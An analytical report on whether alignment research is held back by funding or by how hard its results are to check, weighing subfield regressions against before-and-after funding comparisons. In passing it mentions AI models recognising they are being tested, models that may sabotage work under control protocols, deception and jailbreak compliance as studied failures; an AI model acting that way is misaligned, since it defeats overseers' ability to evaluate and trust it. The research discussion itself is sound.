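# Funding shocks as natural experiments in alignment research

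## The question and the terms it uses

*AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), defines AI alignment research as the attempt to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. This research is needed because training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want. A language model may learn to agree with whatever a user already believes, or to score well on a test without doing the task the test is meant to measure. Alignment researchers study why this happens, how to detect it and how to train it away, many of them with far more capable future systems in mind.

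Many people in alignment research think the field moves too slowly, and they give two reasons. One is that it has too few people and too little money and computing power. The other is that its results are hard to check, so extra work does not add up to reliable knowledge. Comparing branches of the field does not separate these explanations, because the branches differ in both money and ease of checking. An alternative is to follow a single branch through a sudden change in its resources and see how its output changes.

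### Four subfields

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model from its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published Natural Language Autoencoders, a method that turns activations into readable text. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field on the forum LessWrong, reports that an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 with this method found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark transcripts, compared with less than 1 per cent of real-world traffic.

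Developers now steer models largely by asking people to rate outputs and reinforcing the ones they rate highly, which works only as long as the raters can tell good from bad. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to extend human judgement to harder work, for instance by having one model criticise another's answer or by splitting a problem into pieces a person can follow. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that the baseline methods have worked better than he expected, but that less effort has gone into developing such strategies than he had hoped.

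In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers take it for granted that the supervisor is weaker than the model, and ask how much of the model's ability they can still draw out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model and trained a large one on the small one's error-ridden labels. They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

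(score of the large model trained on weak labels − score of the weak supervisor) ÷ (score of the large model trained on correct labels − score of the weak supervisor)

A value of 0 means that the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the bad labels did not reduce its performance. GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80 per cent when the training objective included a term that encourages confident predictions. The results were much poorer on the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model.

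Agent foundations is the mathematical branch of alignment research. Its researchers study idealised agents, which no one has built, hoping to understand what an advanced system would have to be like for people to trust it. One of its results is logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

### Checkability

Checkability means how quickly and reliably others can tell whether a research result is right and useful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it by dividing tasks into crisp and fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy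 to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The troublesome ones are those that people misjudge systematically, so asking more people does not help.

Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. An alignment researcher cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. She has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internals or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over.

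The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about much of the field. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate the results. In the first, they check whether a number went up. In the second, which he calls "normal science", they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. In the third, conceptual research, they can do little except think about it. Much alignment research seems to him like normal science, where people have a decent record of telling good work from bad. He expects evaluation to be a problem mainly in conceptual research. If he is right, the difficulty of checking work cannot explain slow progress in every subfield, and money should do more good in some subfields than in others.

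Whether a result is right and whether it is useful are separate questions, and one can be easy to check when the other is practically impossible. Mathematicians can verify a proof in agent foundations about as reliably as people can verify anything, but they have no test of whether the theorem bears on the systems that companies build. Weak-to-strong generalisation has a score that anyone with the models can compute. But Burns and colleagues point out that it may be easier for a future model to imitate human errors than it was for their large models to imitate a small model's errors, in which case a good score today would overstate how well the method will work on that future model.

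### Two explanations and what they predict

Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the resource explanation in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They write that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers" and that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. An older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, made the same complaint, citing a ratio of roughly 300 capabilities researchers to each safety researcher. But the post also says that OpenAI would have loved to hire more alignment researchers and could not find many great ones. So money and skilled staff are both resources, but money cannot quickly be turned into skilled staff.

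Under the checkability explanation, extra people and money face a different obstacle: in a subfield where nobody can tell wrong results from right ones, newcomers will build on both. Sciences usually correct their mistakes by iteration, in which somebody builds on a wrong result, the new work fails, and the field drops the result. Bowkis and colleagues note that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are not.

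Suppose a subfield publishes 40 papers a year, and ten of them still hold up and have some use five years later (these numbers are invented). A funder then doubles the subfield's budget. If a lack of resources was the obstacle, both figures should rise clearly once the new people have had time to finish their projects. They may well not double, because the strongest researchers and the best ideas probably had funding already. If low checkability was the obstacle, the number of papers could still double to 80, but the number that hold up and have some use would hardly change.

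Both explanations allow for more papers, so a count of papers cannot decide between them. The evidence has to include some measure of whether results held up or whether anyone used them, which low checkability makes hard to obtain. The two explanations can also both be true. A funder who cannot tell good alignment work from bad has a reason to hold money back, and the subfield will then look short of money when the underlying problem is that nobody can judge its work.

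### Who needs the answer

The answer affects what a funder might pay for next. If alignment research is limited by resources, the obvious choice is to fund more salaries, fellowships and compute. If it is limited by how hard results are to check, a large round of new research grants could produce a literature that no one knows how to use, and the same money might do more good if spent on benchmarks, replications and better ways of judging results.

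The question matters more to anyone who expects AI to take over alignment research, because automation would in effect add an enormous amount of cheap research labour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures, among them deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour paid to human researchers. On all seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one.

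That comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Still, the agents' methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the progress looks real. One would expect such progress if researcher time were the constraint, as Chen and colleagues say it is for this kind of work. But they picked these failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed, and they distinguish them from problems that are harder to supervise, such as scalable oversight. Their result therefore supports the resource explanation where checking is easy, but provides almost no evidence about the rest of the field.

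A case from weak-to-strong generalisation shows that more labour can raise a checkable score without an equal gain in usefulness. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of the company's researchers recovered 0.23 of the performance gap in seven days. Agents running on Claude then raised this to 0.97 in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But the gain did not carry over to a production model, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. This one failed transfer does not discredit the method.

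Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval would leave an agent's remaining mistakes concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to look, and that agents with the same weights would tend to make the same mistakes. They fear that a large body of such research could add up to a confident and false assessment that a system is safe, which they consider worse than wasted work. Carlsmith treats problems with evaluation and problems with resources as separate ways for automation to fail, and hopes that agents can first do much of the testable research and use it to improve how the rest is checked. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* doubts that the asymmetry between capabilities and alignment work will go away, because capabilities work is ultimately checked against measures such as revenue, whereas alignment work is checked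 only against fallible human judgement.

### Natural experiments and funding shocks

Nobody is going to assign budgets to alignment subfields at random to settle this question, but researchers can look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes one factor for reasons unrelated to the outcome they study. For example, the petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. Comparing people who chose to use the tool with people who did not would have mixed up the tool's effect with other differences between the two groups. The staggered release avoids this problem because Australians could not use the tool yet, whether or not they wanted to.

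Researchers in such a case want to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the change. Nobody can observe how American petitions would have fared in those eleven weeks without the tool, but the Australian petitions provide an estimate, assuming that petitions in the two countries would otherwise have followed similar trends. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses this design and finds that the tool changed what people wrote without changing how their petitions fared. Alignment research could similarly produce more papers without making more progress.

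A funding shock is a sudden, datable change in the money, staff or compute available to a research area. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, for example, OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers. A shock can also come from a training scheme doubling its intake or a company dissolving a team. A funding shock is a natural experiment only if the change happened for reasons unrelated to how the research was about to develop.

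This report examines the claim that a funding shock within one subfield isolates the effect of resources better than a comparison between subfields does. Interpretability and agent foundations differ in funding, but also in methods, age and, above all, how easily their results can be checked, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences explains a difference in output. Interpretability in one year has far more in common with interpretability two years later. If funding jumps in between while the means of checking results stay roughly the same, a change in output is easier to attribute to the funding.

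The before-and-after comparison depends on the assumption that a funding shock changes a subfield's resources without a change in how easily its work can be checked. This assumption can fail because funders like to give to subfields that have just begun to show results, and a new benchmark can make a subfield both easier to check and more attractive to donors in the same year. Resources and checkability then change together, and the comparison can't separate their effects, which is the same defect as in the comparison it was meant to replace.

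As of October 2026, a search turns up no published study that estimates how a funding shock affects the output of alignment research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a theoretical model to calculate what an extra unit of safety compute achieves. In its main comparison, a unit taken from a developer's other research reduces hazard by 25 percent more than a unit taken from paying customers. Nobody has estimated these figures from an actual change in a budget.

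*A genealogy of AI safety* comes nearest to addressing the question. It compiles 323 dated events and compares grants with yearly counts of papers for each subfield. Interpretability, with about $1 million in itemised grants, had roughly 37 times as many papers per grant dollar as the field's average. This does not show that money hardly matters, because the grant total leaves out both venture capital, including $50 million for one interpretability company, Goodfire, and AI companies' spending on their own interpretability teams. The paper also does not estimate what would have happened with different funding, and its author says the causal explanations are interpretations added to the record of events.

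## Comparing alignment subfields with one another

Comparing subfields requires knowing how many people work in each, how much money they have and what they produce. No official statistics on this exist. The available figures are counts that people compiled from websites, reading lists and conference proceedings.

### Staff, money and papers

A 2025 head count found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research, up from about 300 in 2022. Its author found 70 organisations and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. The doubling is uncertain because the 2022 figure came from a shorter list of organisations. The author also fitted a growth rate of 21 per cent a year to the newer data, which implies a rise of about 77 per cent over three years. But that rate assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, so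 Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010.

Adding up the organisations' staff by category gives 122 full-time equivalents in interpretability, 100 in evaluating models and 8 in agent foundations. Scalable oversight has no total because the author put it under miscellaneous research. Each organisation has only one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability researchers, although Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists teams at the company for control, alignment evaluations and several other topics.

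The head count probably misses a lot of people. A researcher at one of the listed university centres pointed out that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 the author had listed, and that many academics do safety research without using the label. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and calculated that the true total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher.

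Arb Research divides the field more finely, into about 70 research agendas. For many of these, it estimates the number of staff and lists the papers and blog posts published between the ends of November 2024 and November 2025. The last column below shows outputs per staff member.

| Agenda | What its researchers do | Staff (full-time equivalents) | Listed outputs | Outputs per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
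| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | 100–200 | 33 | 0.17–0.33 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's activations into separate concepts | 50–100 | 44 | 0.44–0.88 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple interpretability tools to concrete safety problems | 30–60 | 3 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Control | Get useful work out of a model that may be trying to sabotage it | 5–50 | 22 | 0.44–4.4 |
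| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 | 17 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Safeguards | Build filters that block attacks and harmful answers | 100 or more | 6 | 0.06 or less |

Rough estimates make a control researcher look at least seven times as productive as someone working on safeguards. The staff estimate for control spans a factor of ten, and Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. It also listed some people and papers under several agendas, so the rows overlap. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), someone from the company AE Studio reported that the three outputs listed for its agenda had working links but made-up titles, apparently written by a language model.

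The most detailed count of papers alone comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how safety research treats racial harm. Silva used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The model classified 2,182 as safety papers, including 761 on interpretability, 113 on scalable oversight and 37 on agent foundations. The yearly total of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Most subfields grew, but agent foundations stayed at a handful of papers a year.

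These totals depend heavily on the definition of safety. Only 27 per cent of the papers that an earlier team had classified as safety research also counted as safety under Silva's labels. Most of the rest were labelled as reliability or general machine learning. The totals also depend on which venues are included. Silva found two papers on control in six years of conference proceedings, while Arb Research found 22 outputs on it in a single year, partly because Arb's count includes blog posts and papers that no conference has accepted.

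The staff and paper counts also cover different people. Silva counted 1,282 papers for 2025, more than two for every person in the head count. Most papers have several authors, so many of these authors must be academics whom the head count left out. If academics write most of the interpretability papers and a few non-profit organisations do most of the control research, dividing papers by staff will make interpretability look more productive than it is.

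The funding figures are the worst. Arb Research did not collect public funding figures for its review, according to the review's *Methodology* page, and the grant totals in *A genealogy of AI safety* leave out what companies spend on their own teams. That omission affects some subfields much more than others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 438 academic and 255 corporate papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, and the corporate papers were concentrated in testing, evaluation and alignment. The grant totals therefore miss a good part of the spending in those areas.

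### The regression and its bias

Suppose someone had accurate figures for every subfield. The obvious way to use them would be to fit this equation:

log output = a + b·log resources + g·checkability + error

Here b is the output elasticity, the percentage change in output that follows a one per cent change in resources. If b is 0.3, a subfield that doubles its resources produces 2^0.3 times as much, or about 23 per cent more. The coefficient g is the gain in log output from one more point of checkability at the same level of resources. The constant a sets the baseline level of output, and the error covers everything else that affects output, such as luck or the difficulty of the problems.

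Staff and money come in units, but someone has to invent a scale for checkability and then rate each subfield on it. It is tempting to leave it out and fit a line to output and resources alone. The slope of that line is

Cov(log resources, log output) ÷ Var(log resources)

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity varies, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Replacing log output with the right-hand side of the first equation, and assuming for now that the error is unrelated to resources, gives

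estimated slope = b + g·Cov(log resources, checkability) ÷ Var(log resources)

The second term is the bias. It is zero only if checkability doesn't affect output or isn't correlated with resources. If funders prefer subfields where they can see results, and those subfields also produce more for the same money, the bias is positive and money looks more effective than it is. Funders could also deliberately support neglected subfields whose results are hard to judge, in which case the covariance could be negative and the estimate too low.

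An invented example with four subfields shows how large the bias can get. The true values are a = 0, b = 0.3 and g = 1, and there is no error.

| Subfield | Log resources | Checkability | Log output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |

The covariance of log resources and checkability is 0.6 times the variance of log resources, so the estimated slope is 0.3 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.9, three times the true value of 0.3. A funder who trusted this estimate would expect doubling a budget to raise output by 87 per cent, but the real gain would be 23 per cent. The funder could not detect the error from the fit, because the line accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in log output.

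The natural remedy is to rate checkability after all and add it to the regression. With the perfect data in the table, this gives exactly 0.3. But B and C are the only two subfields that differ in resources and not in checkability, and the estimate of b is just the difference between their log outputs, 1.6 − 1.3, with no contribution from A or D. Overcounting C's output by 35 per cent, which adds 0.3 to its logarithm, doubles the estimate to 0.6. Errors in the ratings have similar effects. Rating C's checkability at 1.5 instead of 1 moves the estimate to 0.47, and rating it at 0.5 moves it to 0.61.

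The regression is this fragile because resources and checkability have a correlation of 0.95 in the example, and few subfields break the pattern. This makes the variance of the estimate of b ten times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. If outputs typically differ from the equation's predictions by 0.2, or roughly 20 per cent, which is modest next to the disagreements between the counts above, the standard error of b is about 0.28. With four subfields and three coefficients, only one degree of freedom is left for estimating the size of the error, so a 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 3.6 in either direction. That range includes anything from a tenfold fall in output to a nearly fifteenfold rise when resources double.

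Comparing more subfields would help, and Arb Research's 70 agendas would provide many more than four. But if the correlation between resources and checkability stayed at 0.95, 70 agendas would estimate b only about as precisely as seven agendas in which the two were uncorrelated. Someone would also have to rate the checkability of all 70, and agendas that share people and papers are not independent observations.

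The number of subfields is partly a matter of taste, and splitting one in two adds a row to the data without adding any facts. For example, *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) treats weak-to-strong generalisation as part of scalable oversight, whereas Arb Research has separate entries for weak-to-strong generalisation, with four outputs, and debate, with six.

The equation also assumes that b is the same in every subfield, but under the checkability explanation b should be lower where results are hard to check. Testing this requires a fourth coefficient, on log resources multiplied by checkability. With four subfields, the equation would then fit perfectly whatever the numbers were, so the fit would provide no evidence.

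### When progress attracts the money

The analysis so far assumes that the error is unrelated to resources. In practice, a striking discovery attracts researchers and funders to a subfield, so a lucky year raises output first and resources afterwards. This adds another term to the estimated slope, Cov(log resources, error) ÷ Var(log resources), which a rating of checkability does not remove. In the extreme case, money has no effect on output, but funders pay each subfield in proportion to the papers it published the year before. If the productive subfields stay productive, the estimated elasticity will be close to 1 even though the true elasticity is 0.

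Emergent misalignment may be an example. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave in many other ways. Arb Research describe this as a new agenda that soon produced a stream of follow-up work. They list 17 outputs and estimate that the agenda has 10 to 50 staff and more than $1 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Hardly anyone can have worked on the topic before the discovery, so at least some of the staff must be there because of the results. In a comparison across subfields, all 17 outputs would count as products of the staff and funding.

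The same problem affects accounts of AI research as a whole. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) notes that funding and government support increased while the number of papers was growing, and suggests that this support drew more researchers in. That is plausible, but governments also had more reason to fund AI once it began to work.

One partial remedy is to compare a subfield's output today with its resources a few years ago, because this year's papers can't have caused a grant from 2022. Using older figures also removes the effect of a single lucky year, but whatever made the subfield promising enough to win that grant may still be making it productive now.

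### What counts as output

All of this assumes that output can be counted the same way in every subfield. Papers are the usual measure because they are easy to count. But Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists three outputs, one of which is a 35-author study of how to uncover a model's hidden objectives. Elsewhere in the review, a blog post by one person counts equally. Some work does not appear as papers. Arb Research note that OpenAI now puts much of its public safety work into system cards, the long reports that come with its models.

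A modest difference in the work each paper takes would outweigh the effect of resources. If a typical paper takes ten times as much work in one subfield as in another, their log outputs will differ by 2.3 for that reason alone. In the four-subfield example, the gap between the least and most productive subfields was 2.9.

A count of papers also includes papers showing that a method does not work. Sparse coding has the most outputs of any agenda in the first table, with 44, but several report problems with its main tool, sparse autoencoders, which lost favour during the same period. Such papers are useful, and a funder may well want more of them, but the count does not distinguish them from advances.

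The review is also biased towards checkable work. Its *Methodology* page says that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about. Work that is hard to judge is also hard to turn into a paper, so it drops out of the count. A regression on these data could therefore suggest that checkable subfields produce more work when their work is only more likely to be counted.

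Citation counts are used to estimate whether anyone used a paper. Citations take years to accumulate, and *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* suggests that this delay is one reason AI papers published after 2020 have fewer of them. More than half of Silva's safety papers date from 2025. Citation counts also depend on the size of the subfield. A good interpretability paper can be cited by hundreds of later papers, while an equally good agent foundations paper has a few dozen possible readers who publish at conferences. Dividing a paper's citations by its subfield's average removes this difference, but it also removes any real difference in how useful the subfields are.

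Papers and citations can give opposite verdicts on the same grants. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, studied education research funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They linked 8,715 awards from 1990 to 2020 to 84,519 publications by the recipients, and compared scholars who had received their first award with scholars who would get one later. They did this separately for four NSF divisions:

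| Change after a first award | Lowest estimate among the divisions | Highest estimate among the divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Publications (regression coefficient) | +0.071 | +0.079 |
| Average citations per paper | −14.7 | −9.3 |
| Average CiteScore of the journals | −0.41 | −0.27 |

CiteScore measures how often other papers cite the articles in a journal. Every estimate is statistically significant except the fall in citations in one division. An evaluator who looked only at publications would conclude that the grants worked, but one who looked only at citations per paper might conclude that they did harm.

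Neither conclusion follows. An average can fall while the total rises. If a scholar with ten papers averaging 30 citations uses a grant to write two more that get six each, her average drops from 30 to 26, but her total rises from 300 to 312. Some education research is also meant for teachers, who may use it without citing it. Gao and colleagues describe their estimates as associations and warn against treating the three measures as interchangeable.

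They also found that publications rose significantly in all four divisions for practical projects, but in only two for theoretical ones. If alignment research is similar, the same grant would add fewer papers in agent foundations than in control because of how theorists publish. This is speculative, since education and alignment research have little in common, but a single elasticity for all subfields would hide any such difference.

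Replications come closer to showing whether a result holds up. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers from four areas and found none that cited a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers that do so runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent, and Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. This seems too strong, because one person coded all ten papers and a paper can hardly cite a replication published after it. Arb Research's list, for example, includes an open-source replication of one of Anthropic's interpretability methods. The sample is also far too small to compare subfields, with only two interpretability papers and one on robustness.

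A funder could instead ask experts to rate the work. Navaie reports a separate exercise in which raters scored eight alignment papers against a list of good research practices. Their agreement reached 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people can agree on whether a paper documents its claims properly. Whether the claims are true or useful is less clear-cut, and experts may agree about that and all be wrong. Experts also tend to know one subfield well, so asking interpretability researchers to rate interpretability and agent-foundations researchers to rate agent foundations would compare the judges as much as the work.

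Measuring performance on a set task avoids much of this. Weak-to-strong generalisation has a metric called "performance gap recovered", and interpretability researchers have begun to build benchmarks for their methods. But nobody knows how to convert a gap recovered of 0.8 into a score on an interpretability benchmark, and agent foundations has no such task. The measure is therefore available only for subfields whose work is already easy to check, and not for the ones they would need to be compared with.

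Subfields can also be compared by whether developers use their methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that scalable oversight has made progress in limited settings but finds no documented case of a leading developer using its protocols in production, whereas control techniques are starting to be applied to AI agents as they run. By this measure, control is ahead of scalable oversight, although it is far behind in Silva's conference counts, with 2 papers to 113. Adoption is an imperfect measure too, because companies don't always publish what they do, and methods meant for far more capable models have had few chances to be used. Still, it seems a better guide to usefulness than the number of papers, at least for subfields that aim at present-day systems.

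### Differences that a funding shock cannot show

These problems make a cross-subfield estimate of b close to worthless at present. Estimating g, however, may require comparing subfields. A funding shock in one subfield is informative only if checkability stays the same, so it can't show what would happen if checkability were higher. Learning that requires either a subfield whose results have become easier to check or several subfields that differ in checkability. Even a researcher with one clean funding shock in interpretability and another in agent foundations would have to compare the two to learn anything about the effect of checkability.

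Comparisons between subfields can also cover much longer periods. A grant's effects may be visible for only two or three years before other changes obscure them, which is too short to train a generation of researchers or to find out that a line of theory leads nowhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation most closely associated with agent foundations, dates from 2000, and the head count lists its technical work as ending in 2024. If a subfield has had paid researchers for that long and people still disagree about whether its theorems apply to real systems, that is weak evidence that more time and money would not have settled the question. It is weak because the staff was tiny throughout, and a larger one might have found the connection.

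## Comparing one subfield before and after a change in resources

A subfield's methods, its publishing habits and the difficulty of checking its results usually change little from one year to the next, so a comparison of the subfield with its own past leaves them out. To see this in the regression equation, write it once for the year before a funding shock and once for the year after, and subtract:

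change in log output = b × change in log resources + g × change in checkability + change in error

If a subfield's checkability stays the same, comparing its output before and after a change in resources cancels the term that biased the comparison between subfields, so nobody needs to rate checkability on an invented scale. In the four-subfield example, comparing the subfields with one another gave an elasticity of 0.9 when the true value was 0.3. Suppose that only subfield B now receives money, which raises its log resources from 1 to 1.5. Its log output rises from 1.3 to 1.45, so the estimated elasticity is 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3, which matches the true value.

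Differences in what counts as output largely disappear too, because all the papers come from the same subfield.

Comparing a subfield with itself before and after a change in resources removes the effect of how easily its results can be checked only if that affects just the level of output. Checkability may also affect growth, because researchers who find mistakes quickly spend less time building on them. A checkable subfield would then grow faster than the others even if none of them received new money, so a before-and-after comparison has to allow for that growth.

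### From 68 extra papers to 7

Suppose a subfield publishes 100 papers in one year, receives a large grant, and publishes 168 in the next (all the numbers in this example are invented). The crudest estimate credits the grant with 68 papers. But the subfield had been growing by 40 per cent a year, so 140 papers were due anyway. The trend-adjusted estimate is

effect = output after − output before × (1 + usual growth rate)

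or 168 − 100 × 1.4 = 28 papers.

This still credits the grant with everything else that happened that year. Difference-in-differences removes some of that by using a comparison subfield that went through the same year without the grant. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, give the basic formula:

effect = (funded subfield after − funded subfield before) − (comparison subfield after − comparison subfield before)

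The formula assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the grant, both subfields would have changed by the same amount. They can start at different levels, so a funder can favour large or checkable subfields without biasing the estimate, as long as this preference is unrelated to how their output would have changed anyway.

Suppose the comparison subfield went from 50 papers to 69. The formula then gives 68 − 19 = 49. But a subfield half the size would probably add fewer papers anyway, so comparing percentage growth, which amounts to using logarithms, seems more sensible. The comparison subfield grew by 38 per cent. At that rate the funded one would have reached 138 papers, so the effect is 168 − 138 = 30 instead of 49. Roth and colleagues warn that trends that are parallel in counts will usually not be parallel in logs, and that it is often unclear which to use.

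Both versions ignore the fact that the subfields may already have been growing at different rates. If the comparison subfield usually grew by 20 per cent a year, it was due 60 papers, and its 69 beat the trend by 15 per cent. Perhaps a popular new model gave everyone more to study. If the same good year would have lifted the funded subfield by 15 per cent as well, it should have published 140 × 1.15 = 161 papers without the grant:

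effect = funded subfield's output − its predicted output × (comparison subfield's output ÷ its predicted output)

This comes to 168 − 140 × (69 ÷ 60) = 7 papers, down from 68.

A difference of seven papers could easily be due to chance. If papers appear independently of one another, a count with an expected value of 161 typically varies by its square root, about 13. The true variation is probably larger, because a laboratory may release several papers at once. The comparison subfield's count of 69 also varies by chance, by about 8, which shifts the prediction for the funded subfield by 19. Together, these give a typical error of about 23 papers, even if the growth rates of 40 and 20 per cent are exactly right.

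With data for several earlier years, an evaluator can check whether the two subfields moved in parallel before the change. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020), a guide to common flaws in policy studies, points out that this check is impossible with only one observation before the change and one after. Even with more data, the check is weak. Roth and colleagues show that if the trends differ steadily by an amount the test would detect only half the time, the comparison will find a false effect half the time, ten times as often as the usual 5 per cent standard allows. Trends can also be parallel for years and then separate for a reason unrelated to the change being studied. For example, boys and girls grow at similar rates until about 13, so a comparison of their heights could wrongly attribute boys' later extra growth to bar mitzvahs, which take place at that age.

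Choosing the comparison takes some knowledge of the science. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) studied the limits that the US government placed on funding for human embryonic stem cell research in 2001. They compared this research mainly with RNA interference, another recent breakthrough in the life sciences, which the policy did not directly affect. They looked for an area that resembled stem cell research before the policy and would have continued to develop in a similar way without it, and they recommend asking scientists in both areas whether the match makes sense.

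They also measure output by following citations to a set of core papers from before the policy, rather than by counting papers on a topic. In alignment research, this would fix a subfield's boundaries before the money arrives, so that nobody could enlarge the subfield by relabelling their work. The method would fail if the grant changed whom people cite, for instance because applicants wanted to please reviewers.

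### A comparison built from several subfields

Often no single subfield is a good match for the affected one, so synthetic control compares it with a weighted average of several. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) explains that the researcher chooses non-negative weights that add up to one, so that the average resembles the affected subfield as closely as possible before the shock. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after the shock. If the affected subfield were interpretability, the average might be 60 per cent robustness and 40 per cent scalable oversight. Usually only a few subfields receive any weight, so readers can see what the estimate depends on and can object if, for example, they know that robustness had its own windfall that year.

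*The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* applies the method to a single research area. In 2004 California committed $3 billion over ten years to stem cell research, and the state then produced 20 per cent more publications on the subject than its synthetic counterpart.

Alignment research is a harder case because a weighted average can't be larger than its largest component. Interpretability has far more papers in Silva's conference counts than scalable oversight or agent foundations, so no weighted average of those two can match it. Abadie suggests comparing growth rates instead in such cases, but notes that this can make the data noisier.

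Silva's counts also go back only to 2020, while Abadie recommends a long period before the shock. With a few noisy years and dozens of possible components, some mixture will fit the past by luck. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) lists it as a mistake to choose a version of the method by how closely it fits the past.

Judging whether an effect is real also requires many comparison subfields. The usual standard errors work poorly when only one group received the money, and Roth and colleagues mention permutation tests as an alternative. In the simplest version, the researcher pretends that each unfunded subfield received the grant, estimates an effect for each, and sees where the funded subfield ranks. With nine comparison subfields, the funded one will rank first by chance one time in ten. Lowering that to the conventional one in twenty would require 19. Arb Research's 70 agendas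 would provide enough comparisons, but many are tiny and some overlap.

### The dose

The size of a funding shock relative to the subfield's existing resources matters more than its size in dollars. With an output elasticity of 0.3, a 10 per cent rise in resources multiplies output by 1.1^0.3, a gain of about 3 per cent. If the subfield was expected to produce 161 papers, that is about five more, far too few to notice.

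An elasticity of 0.3 is a guess for alignment research, but it has some support from elsewhere. *The impact of money on science* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2019) uses the fact that American universities have more money for research after their football teams do unexpectedly well. It estimates an elasticity of 0.28 for published articles and about 1 for patent applications.

An estimated effect normally has to be about twice its typical error to be statistically significant. In the worked example, that means 46 papers, or 29 per cent of the expected total. At an elasticity of 0.3, the subfield's resources would have to more than double to produce an effect that large, and even then the estimate would fall short of significance about half the time.

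Funding changes that are large relative to a subfield are easiest to find in small subfields, which publish too few papers to show an effect. If $1 million pays five researchers for a year, it would add 4 per cent to the 122 interpretability staff in the 2025 head count and 63 per cent to the 8 people in agent foundations. The predicted gains in output are about 1 per cent and 16 per cent. Agent foundations averages about six conference papers a year, so a 16 per cent gain is about one extra paper a year.

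### Growth, new tools and timing

The prediction of 161 papers depends on the assumptions that past growth would continue and that the grant was the only relevant difference between the two subfields' years. Both are doubtful in alignment research.

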